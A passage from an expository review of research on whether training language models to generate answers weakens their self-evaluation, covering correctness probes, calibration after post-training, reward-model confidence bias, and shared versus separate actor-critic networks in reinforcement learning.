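Researchers can also test for shared machinery by studying behaviour, a method that works on larger models. If a model judges by drawing on the same knowledge it uses to answer, it should judge best on the questions it can answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 11 models judge answers from three others on 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple-choice questions and writing.

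At first, answering questions and judging answers seem closely linked. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. Each model also judged much better on questions it had answered correctly itself. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was 91% on those questions and 35% on the rest.

Much of that difference comes from the answers, not the judge. A question that the judge can answer is often easy enough for the other model too, so most answers in the first group are right. The judges also accepted too many answers. The share they called right was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right, which raises a judge's score wherever most answers are right.

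Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the answer being judged was right. With *G* for the judge answering correctly, *J* for the judge ruling correctly and *A* for the other model answering correctly, it is:

$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

For example, if *G* and *J* correlate at 0.4, and *A* correlates with *G* at 0.3 and with *J* at 0.5, the partial correlation between *G* and *J*, controlling for *A*, is 0.30. Across 33 combinations of model and dataset, covering three representative datasets, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 and never reached 0.5.

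Lin and colleagues infer that judging is largely independent of answering, which goes somewhat beyond the data. Even two attempts by one model at the same question would not correlate perfectly, because sampling adds noise. On GSM8K, the strongest models made so few errors that there was little variation to correlate. A weak correlation could also come from one shared circuit that the model uses inconsistently.

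The most informative result came when the researchers gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. The judges could already work out many of these answers but had not reliably used that ability when judging. With an answer in the prompt, a judge only needs to compare two texts. The consistency heads make the same kind of comparison on a much smaller scale, although Lin and colleagues did not examine circuits.

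### Reading correctness from hidden states

Researchers usually train probes for correctness on hidden states, the model's activations at a chosen layer and token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that often reach several intermediate answers in a long chain of reasoning. They took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained an answer, and trained a small classifier on it to predict whether that answer was right.

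On new problems from the same test, most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.7, and many needed only a linear classifier. Most were also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10 or less. When the researchers stopped an 8-billion-parameter model as soon as its probe's confidence reached 85%, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without this early stopping, the model kept reasoning after the probe showed high confidence in an answer.

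A probe can also find a signal that is largely absent from the model's own reports. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to detect wrong solutions by the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 200 mathematics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.82 for agreement among five samples, 0.72 for P(True) and 0.67 for stated confidence. The model gave its wrong solutions an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 it gave its right ones.

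The size of that gap is uncertain. In a smaller evaluation on 89 problems in the same study, the full-solution probe scored 0.80, and on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 the held-out score was 0.74. A probe may also be detecting hard questions instead of wrong answers, so Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe gave the wrong solutions clearly higher error scores in three of four models, but the difference was small in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

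The probe helped little with the harder test of choosing among solutions to the same problem. With 12 solutions per problem from the 3-billion-parameter model, choosing the one with the probe's lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was right on 88% of the problems. A score that mostly reflects a problem's difficulty would produce this pattern. Such a score would help identify questions that need a second look, but it would be a poor guide to which answer is right.

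### Whether post-training weakens the signal

Zhang and colleagues compared two relatives of the Llama-3.1-8B base model and found that a probe worked much better on the version fine-tuned on long reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1 than on the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is the opposite of what we would expect if generation training destroyed the information needed for judging, which should make probes do worse on later versions of a model. But neither of these models is an earlier stage of the other. The reasoning text also contains many written checks, such as passages that begin "wait" or "double-check", so the probe's better performance may come from the model's practice at checking rather than solving.

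Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, directly compared base models with their later versions. For each version of Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the average difference between its activations for true and false versions of simple factual statements. This difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that separates true from false, and it was nearly the same in the base, supervised fine-tuned and fully post-trained models. A probe built from the base model's activations also worked on the fully post-trained model, with 95.9% accuracy on statements about cities, compared with 94.7% for that model's own probe. Across six sets of statements, the two probes' accuracies never differed by more than four percentage points.

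Adding the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, could also switch the model's output between "true" and "false", and the base model's direction worked about as well in the post-trained models as their own. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the information can affect the model's output. But recognising that a city is in a certain country is much easier than judging one's own proof, and the post-trained models had been through many kinds of training besides RLVR.

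*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, through 13 checkpoints to isolate the effect of RLVR. Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic errors in the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and trained probes to detect the effect on a later step. For one type of error, adding 3 to a number in the calculation, the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend. Results for the other two types were equally stable. A control probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. The method could therefore detect changes from training, but it showed no change in how the model represented errors.

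The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so any earlier damage would go undetected. The training was also mild, raising first-attempt accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%. Such mild training is a weak test because testing a probe on a model that has barely changed doesn't reveal whether the probe survives change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) left models trained by reinforcement learning alone out of its main study for this reason. In a preliminary run on safety prompts, their activations were almost identical to those of their base models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction), and a probe from the base model still worked.

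These results are evidence against a general loss of the information that models use to judge answers, but they don't rule out a loss in the most important case, where a model judges its own work after long RLVR training has greatly improved its answers.

### Lost, or present but unused

To test whether information has been lost, an experimenter should train a new probe on each version of the model. If an old probe fails on the new version but a new probe succeeds, training has moved the information rather than erased it. If the new probe also fails, the information may be gone, or it may have become too complex for a linear classifier. Because the experimenter trains the probe on graded answers, a successful probe shows that someone with those grades could extract the information, but not that the model does.

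Probe results also depend on what the probe is trained to detect. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the early steps of multi-step arithmetic problems. In each of their five model set-ups, a probe told flawed contexts from sound ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong, since a model may recover from a mistake or carry it forward. Bangera and Gupta's stable probes also detect planted errors, so their stability need not extend to judgements of the final answer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes for truth got worse when only superficial features of the text changed. A drop in probe performance after training could therefore come from a change in the model's writing style.

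Even a genuine signal may not influence what the model does. Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to improve answers by shifting activations away from the error direction, prompting the model to revise solutions the probe had flagged, and copying activations from right solutions into wrong ones. None of these helped much, and some of the copying reduced accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is a readout of the computation and not a cause of the errors. But their experiments tested whether the signal could repair an answer, and self-evaluation requires less than that, since a model could use the signal to say "incorrect" without knowing how to fix the mistake.

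Other work suggests that miscalibrated stated confidence often comes from the last step, when the model turns an internal signal into words. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an expected calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's written probabilities. When the model wrote 93%, it was right 70% of the time. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a compact circuit that produces high numbers whether or not the answer is correct. Its researchers suspect that post-training strengthens this circuit, but they have not yet compared it with earlier checkpoints. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training seems mainly to change a late step that maps an existing signal to the stated number. If generation training distorts the same step, a model's stated confidence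 could become much less accurate while probes remain as accurate as before.

### The cost of separate circuits

Separate circuits for answering and checking would weaken the case for interference. If training on answers mainly adjusts the upper layers, where the sum is computed, the comparison heads in lower layers could remain almost unchanged. But separation also removes a reason to expect better solving to improve checking. A model can learn much harder arithmetic and still approve "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples", because it computes the correct sum too late to affect the verdict. If the circuits were shared, changes that improved or harmed the computation would also affect the check.

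Real networks probably lie between these extremes. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the two circuits by the layers they occupy, so the circuits could still share some weights, and generation training can alter weights in every layer. A model that reasons before its verdict can also get around the order of the layers. Once it has written "5 + 8 = 13", the correct result is part of its input, and even the lower layers can compare 13 with the 16 in the solution. Better solving would then improve checking, but the check would also depend on the model's ability to solve the problem. Lin and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, giving judges their own answers improved their verdicts only for models that could answer more than half of the questions. A model that repeats its original mistake while checking will get the same wrong number and accept the answer.

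## Earlier experiments with networks that both act and judge

Years before language models judged their own answers, researchers ran nearly fair comparisons of shared and separate weights, mostly in programs that learn to play games. Such a program often has two outputs, one to choose moves and one to predict how well it will do. The results were mixed. Sharing weights between the outputs slowed learning in a set of video games, while merging two networks into one in Go made predictions of the outcome more accurate.

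### The value function as self-evaluation

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, such as the position on a board, takes an action and collects rewards. Its policy gives a probability to each possible action. Its value function estimates the total reward still to come if the agent keeps following that policy:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \mid s\right]$$

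The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is 1 for winning the game, a value of 0.7 is a forecast that the agent will win 70% of the time from this position, given how it plays. P(IK) is the form of self-evaluation most like the value function, because the value function predicts success before the agent acts.

Researchers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. The critic learns by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the results. Training uses those predictions as a baseline for the actor, reinforcing actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. In a shared design, the actor and critic are small output heads on one trunk. Each objective produces a gradient, which gives the direction of weight changes that improves that objective fastest, and training updates the trunk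 using a weighted sum of the two gradients.

### Separate phases for acting and judging

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) identified two drawbacks of sharing a network between the policy and the value function. The developer has to decide how to weight the two objectives, and under any weighting one may interfere with the other. Both heads must also train on the same data the same number of times, although a value function can usually reuse data more often than a policy can. But sharing also has a large benefit, because features learned for one task help with the other. The researchers compared standard PPO with a two-network version on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, and concluded that sharing was critical.

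Their algorithm, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), tries to keep the benefit without the costs by alternating between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, PPO trains a policy network and a separate value network. By default this phase lasts 32 rounds. In each round the agent plays, and each network makes one pass over the new data.
2. In the auxiliary phase, an extra value head on the policy network learns to predict the returns from all 32 rounds, in six passes over the stored data. The separate value network gets more training at the same time.

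The agent never uses the extra head's predictions. The head exists only to push features that are useful for judging into the policy network, a process called distillation. This could also change how the agent plays, so the auxiliary phase adds a penalty to the prediction error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(V(s) - V_{\text{target}})^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi)\right]$$

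The KL divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved since the phase began. If the agent went left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and the training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. If the training changes the features but not the probabilities, the divergence is zero.

PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned version of PPO in nearly every game. Cobbe and colleagues then varied the parts of the algorithm one at a time. One pass over each batch was almost always best or close to best for PPG's policy, whereas PPO did best with three. The researchers infer that PPO's extra passes helped only because they trained the value function more. In the auxiliary phase, extra passes kept helping up to about six. Running the auxiliary phase more often, up to every two rounds, hurt performance. They suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs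 the policy somewhat, even with the penalty.

Another variant, the closest to generation training, used a single network and blocked the value gradient from reaching the shared layers during the policy phase. For 32 rounds at a time, only the policy objective changed the shared layers, and the value head could adjust only its own final layer. Cobbe and colleagues had worried that the value function would train poorly this way, but the variant performed almost as well as the version with two networks. Training the shared layers only to act therefore did not damage the value function enough to hurt the agent's performance much, at least when an auxiliary phase followed.

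This is indirect evidence about judging, because the study reports game scores and not the accuracy of the value function. PPG mainly protects the policy from the value objective, while the interference thesis concerns the opposite effect, in which training on answers damages judging. A language model could have one problem without the other.

### AlphaGo Zero's merged network

Early versions of the Go program AlphaGo used one network to choose moves and another to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, combined the two. DeepMind (2017) described the change in its announcement as a gain in efficiency, but the technical paper reports that combining the networks also improved predictions of the winner.

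In that paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the loss that trains both heads:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *v* is the predicted result and *z* is the actual one, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The vector **p** holds the network's move probabilities, and **π** holds the better ones that the program finds by searching ahead. The last term discourages large weights.

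To isolate the effect of merging, the researchers trained several networks with this loss on the same two million games. One had a single tower of 20 blocks with two heads, and another had two such towers with one head each. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting the moves of professional players, but it predicted the winners of their games more accurately. It was also about 600 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger player wins more than 95% of games.

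The Elo figure overstates the benefit to judgement. Each program had five seconds per move, and running one network takes less computation than running two, which leaves more time for search. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this but attribute more of the gain to the shared representation. The error in predicting winners is better evidence because it doesn't depend on search. This measure is the squared error divided by four, which equals the Brier score of the predicted chance of winning. Extra capacity can't explain the result either, since the merged network had one tower and the separate networks had two between them.

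According to the researchers, serving two objectives regularises the network, discouraging solutions that fit only the training data. A value function needs regularisation because every position in a game has the same winner, so a network can reduce its training error by memorising games. An earlier 12-layer value network had an error of 0.19 on the human games it trained on and 0.37 on new ones. A merged 20-block network trained on human games had errors of 0.177 and 0.185. But the newer network also had a different architecture, and the researchers gave its value objective a low weight to limit memorisation, so merging may account for only part of the improvement.

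These results are the clearest case of shared weights helping a judge, but the test positions came from professional games, so the networks were judging other players' prospects rather than their own. The merged network was also slightly worse at predicting moves, but this does not show that it had become worse at acting. In another of the paper's experiments, a network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse.

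### How actors and critics specialise

The Procgen and Go results could differ because acting and judging overlap more in some settings than in others. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns a higher reward for each correct decision to accept or reject a part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. To act well, it needs to know only whether the current part is defective, but to predict a perfect inspector's future reward, it needs to know how many parts are left. If the trunk kept only the number of parts left, the agent could do no better than to reject every part.

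From this, Garcin and colleagues argue that one representation will generally not be optimal for both tasks. This goes further than the usual explanation, that the two gradients conflict, because it attributes the difficulty to what the tasks require. However, the argument assumes that an optimal representation discards everything its task doesn't need, and a trunk with spare capacity could keep the information each task needs.

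The researchers tested the idea on Procgen with PPO, PPG and DCPG, a close variant of PPG. For each trained network, they estimated how much of the information about future reward in the agent's observations remained in the network's internal representation. The table gives the percentages.

| Algorithm | Shared trunk | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89.3 | 90.1 | 93.7 |
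| PPG | 85.9 | 94.1 | 99.2 |
| DCPG | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.5 |

The separate critic kept more than the shared trunk in all three cases, as the interference thesis predicts. The difference for PPO is too small to mean much, given standard errors of two to three points, but for PPG it is 13 points. However, the separate critics also received more value training. PPO's separate critic made nine passes over each batch, compared with three for the shared network, and PPG's shared trunk received value gradients only in the auxiliary phase. Some or all of the advantage may therefore come from the extra training rather than from separate weights.

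When the actor and critic were separate networks trained with PPO, the critic encoded 35% more information about which game level the agent was in than the shared trunk did, and the actor encoded 20% less. Knowing the level helps the critic predict the score, which depends on what lies ahead, but an actor that relies on recognising levels may fail on new ones.

PPO also scored higher in games with separate networks, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. In the same games, Cobbe and colleagues had found that PPO scored lower without sharing. The training schedule may explain the disagreement. Garcin and colleagues gave the separate actor one pass over each batch and the critic nine, which fits the evidence from PPG that a policy needs few passes and a value function needs many. If so, much of the benefit of separate networks comes from being able to train each one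 for a different number of passes.

Even separate networks were not independent. With PPO, the separate actor's representation contained 37% more information about future reward than the shared trunk did, although no value gradient ever reached it. The actor hardly improved at extracting this information from its observations, with the share extracted rising only from 89.3% to 90.1% in the table. The observations themselves had changed because the critic's predictions shape the actor's training, and the agent had learned to play in ways that made its future reward easier to predict. A critic can therefore look better because the behaviour it judges has become more predictable. Language models whose remaining errors become harder to spot present the reverse problem, and both problems call for testing every judge on the same cases.

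How much the two tasks differ also depends on the problem. Huh (2021), in *Mix and Mask Actor-Critic Methods*, trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart and found that the features of separate policy and value networks became more alike during training, especially in the middle layers. The task's state is four numbers, such as the pole's angle and the cart's speed, and both networks probably need most of them.

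Researchers have not settled on one design. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes a shared representation as typical but uses two networks that share no weights, because it studies how well an agent generalises. Its policy network still has an extra head that learns to estimate how much better or worse each action is than expected, so the network that acts also learns a kind of judging.

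### A tug-of-war over word embeddings

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) also compared shared and separate weights in language networks. In *ELECTRA*, they trained a generator and a discriminator together. They hid about 15% of the tokens in a text, the generator filled the gaps, and the discriminator labeled every token as original or replaced. For example, if "landed" is hidden in "The pilot landed the plane", the generator might write "boarded". The discriminator therefore judges generated text, although its purpose is to learn about language. After this training, the researchers discarded the generator and fine-tuned the discriminator on other tasks.

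Clark and colleagues tried three degrees of weight sharing between a generator and a discriminator of equal size, and measured the discriminator's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The score was 83.6 with no shared weights, 84.3 with shared embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) and 84.4 with all weights shared. They suggest that sharing embeddings helps because the generator trains them more thoroughly. The generator computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so each of its updates adjusts all of the embeddings, while the discriminator's updates adjust only those of tokens in the text.

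Having one network do both jobs didn't lower the judge's GLUE scores. But GLUE tests language understanding after further training, so a network could score well on it even if it had become worse at spotting replaced words.

Two further results support the idea that generating prepares a network to judge. When the researchers trained the generator first and the discriminator afterwards, the discriminator sometimes learned almost nothing unless it started from a copy of the generator's weights. They also found that generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator worked best, and they speculate that a stronger generator makes the task too hard.

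In *DeBERTaV3*, He, Gao and Chen (2021) found that sharing even the embeddings has a drawback, which they call a tug-of-war. The generator learns to treat words with similar meanings as near-substitutes, which pulls their embeddings together, while the discriminator has to distinguish between those words, which pushes their embeddings apart.

Their fix blocks one of the two gradients. The discriminator uses the generator's embeddings plus a correction of its own:

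$$E_D = \text{sg}(E_G) + E_\Delta$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes on the values of *E*<sub>G</sub> unchanged but blocks the discriminator's gradients, so only the generator's objective changes *E*<sub>G</sub>, and only the discriminator's objective changes the correction, *E*<sub>Δ</sub>. The table compares this arrangement with full sharing and with separate embeddings. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings. The last two columns give the fine-tuned discriminator's scores on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test.

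| Embeddings | Generator similarity | Discriminator similarity | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.02 | 0.02 | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| Separate | 0.45 | 0.02 | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| Shared, one gradient blocked | 0.45 | 0.29 | 89.3 | 87.2 |

When the two networks shared embeddings, the similarity was 0.02, the same as when the discriminator had its own. The discriminator's objective evidently dominated, which is unsurprising because its loss had 50 times the weight of the generator's. The generator also learned more slowly than with separate embeddings. The documented harm was therefore that judging interfered with generating, as it did in PPG.

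Of the three discriminators, the one that shared nothing with the generator performed worst. The best one used the generator's embeddings and added its own correction to them. He and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing the conflict while keeping the useful information. The discriminator may have gained from having its own correction, from learning alongside a better generator, or from both. The differences are at most two points, and the models shared only embeddings, so the experiment shows little about conflict in deeper layers.

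### What carries over to language models

The terms apply easily to language models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) describes these models as policies over tokens. Each token is an action, and a value head on such a model is a critic.

The training in these experiments is less similar to RLVR. In all of them, the judge had its own objective, either throughout or at regular intervals, so its gradients could repair any damage from training the actor. RLVR has only the actor's objective, whereas *DeBERTaV3* had two that pulled against each other, so nothing in RLVR pulls the shared weights back towards good judgement. PPG's single-network variant also trains the trunk without a judging objective during each policy phase, but its value head kept learning and the auxiliary phase soon retrained the trunk. These studies are therefore better evidence about training one network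 for both tasks than about what happens to a judge that gets no training.

Scale could also weaken the conflict. The largest networks in Garcin and colleagues' size comparison had about five million parameters. Current language models have billions and may have room for the features both tasks need. But in that comparison, a larger shared network still performed worse than separate ones, so limited capacity may not be the whole problem.

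Pretraining also affects what a model gains or loses by sharing weights. The game agents started from random weights, so sharing gave the actor features that it would otherwise have had to discover from rewards alone. A language model has already learned much about language and mathematics before RLVR begins, so it has less to gain from sharing and, unlike a randomly initialised agent, has existing abilities to lose. None of the game experiments measured that kind of loss. ELECTRA's experiment with a discriminator that started from the generator's weights shows that learning to generate can be good preparation for judging, but the two networks no longer shared weights once the discriminator's training began.

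Finally, a value head is a separate output that a developer can retrain without changing how the agent acts. A language model usually outputs its judgement as words, through the same layer that produces its answers, so training on answers can change the judgement even if the trunk still separates right answers from wrong ones. It also has no separate head where a developer could block a gradient. But PPG's penalty on changes in behaviour doesn't depend on a separate head. A developer could apply the same kind of penalty to the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" on a stored set of answers while training the model to solve new problems, although this would preserve the model's earlier mistakes in judging along with its skill.

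## Calibration before and after post-training

Most language models receive by far the largest share of their generation training in pretraining, which rewards them for predicting text, not for judging whether their own answers are right. Self-evaluation still develops from this training. Base models are often well calibrated about their own answers, so generation training does not always damage this ability. The evidence for damage comes mostly from post-training, when developers reward good answers instead of accurate prediction.

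### Self-evaluation in base models

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave to the letters closely matched how often those options were right, and calibration improved with size in almost every case. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

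P(True) also improved with model size. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers in general, and this gap was wider for larger models. The larger models also had a harder task, because models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a small model had written them.

P(IK) required extra training, so it shows what a pretrained network can readily learn to report. After training on trivia questions alone, the 52-billion-parameter model separated the trivia questions it could answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. On tasks outside this training, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.624 for GSM8K, and calibration was often poor. The researchers also compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that P(IK) measures more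 than question difficulty.

These models differ in size and are not successive stages of one training run. Pretraining text also includes graded exams, corrections and reviews, so it gives a model some practice at judging. But the results still refute the strongest form of the thesis, that any training on generation makes self-evaluation worse.

### Why prediction rewards honest probabilities

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose a kind of question has two possible answers, and the more likely one is right 60% of the time. The table compares the average cross-entropy with the average 0-or-1 reward under RLVR.

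| Probability given to the likelier answer | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 70% | 0.696 | 0.540 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 0.598 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency. But the reward keeps rising as the model gives the likelier answer more often, so a model whose answers match the true frequencies gets less reward than one that always gives the likelier answer.

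This explains the calibration of single tokens, but a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied what they call semantic calibration, which is the calibration of agreement among samples. They group samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Their explanation of why base models are calibrated in this sense has three steps:

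1. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, a simple correction would lower its cross-entropy. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of its favourite answer by 0.64, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to one, turns 70% into 60%. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind helps.
2. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn.
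3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

Only the first step has a full proof. For the other two, the researchers proved weaker statements and ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Size made no clear difference to calibration, unlike in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues.

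If the third step is right, calibration should fail when a model reasons at length, because the model cannot know its answer in advance. It did fail on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, where base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next. No training took place between the measurements with and without reasoning, so a study that compares a base model answering directly with a tuned model that reasons would mix the effects of reasoning and training.

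Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more direct link between generating and judging. They turn a base model into a judge by calling a text valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test this judge on an equal mix of valid texts and random errors. With *V* for the set of valid texts and *E* for the set of plausible errors, they prove that:

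$$\text{generation error} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{judging error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term δ measures miscalibration. If δ is near zero and errors vastly outnumber valid texts, a model that generates errors 10% of the time can misjudge at most about 5% of the test. A calibrated model that generates few errors must therefore also be able to judge texts well. If post-training raises δ to 0.3, the same generator could misjudge up to 20%, so the guarantee weakens as calibration worsens. The theorem also covers an easier task than self-evaluation, because a random error is easier to reject than a mistake to which the model assigns high probability.

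### The loss after post-training

In 2023 OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training with reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, not by asking the model how sure it was.

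*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interprets the drop in calibration after post-training as a result of teaching the model to make fewer false statements. A base model imitates its training text, including confident statements of obscure facts that it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training that teaches the model to avoid such statements makes it more truthful, but it also makes the model imitate the text less closely, and so less calibrated in that sense.

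Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated too, usually through overconfidence. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but calibration became much worse after the next stage, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does, whereas DPO trains the model to raise the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, so the absolute probabilities can drift.

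### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Stated confidence can also rise because reward models favour confident responses. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of responses from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. When they gave the reward model ArmoRM two copies of the better response, it scored the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence copy 2,884 times and below it 89 times. For the worse responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374. When the worse response had the high-confidence line and the better one had the low-confidence line, ArmoRM scored the worse one higher in 59% of pairs, up from 8% without the added lines. A DPO-trained model used as a judge had a milder form of the same bias.

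Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias explains why RLHF makes models overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models trained with PPO or DPO stated high confidence almost every time, while the versions before this training gave a wider range of numbers. The researchers conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their full results are less clear. Across 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, ECE was worse after PPO in 11 and better in 13, while AUROC was worse in 15 and better in 9. Most of the AUROC values were between 0.5 and 0.65 before PPO, so stated confidence carried little information that training could remove.

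AUROC fell more consistently in a variant of the experiment. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts did not ask for confidence. When the researchers added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the biased reward model, AUROC ended below its starting value in 20 of the 24 combinations. This is strong evidence that rewarding confidence statements with a biased score makes them worse, but weaker evidence for interference, because showing interference would require damage from training that rewards only the answers.

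The team tried two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. In one reward model, this cut the preference for high confidence on bad responses from 94% to 38%, and left its ability to tell good responses from bad almost unchanged. The second, PPO-C, corrects the reward during training:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

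Here *r̂* is the reward for the response without its confidence statement, *r̄* is a running average of such rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% adds 0.8 to the reward if the response scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 from it if the response scores one point below.

PPO-C gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 combinations, but a higher AUROC in only 16. For Llama3-8B reasoning through GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.155, while AUROC rose only from 0.523 to 0.558. PPO-C mostly lowered the model's confidence in all its answers and did much less to help it identify its errors.

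### The reward and the algorithm

Reinforcement learning can preserve calibration if the reward favours honest probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, the same score as in pretraining. One task used synthetic questions from 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells, and the outcomes came from laboratory data. AUROC is the chance that an event that happened got a higher probability than one that didn't.

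| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, biology | AUROC, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each answer with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. That division caused the whole problem. For example, suppose the true chance of an event is 70% and the model generates a group of two predictions, 80% and 95%. Training should favour 80% because it is closer to the truth.

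- If the event happens, the rewards are −0.22 and −0.05, so the 95% prediction is 0.09 above the group's average.
- If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −1.61 and −3.00, and the 95% prediction is 0.69 below average.
- Weighted by their chances, these give the 95% prediction an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.69, or about −0.15. Training makes it less likely, as it should.
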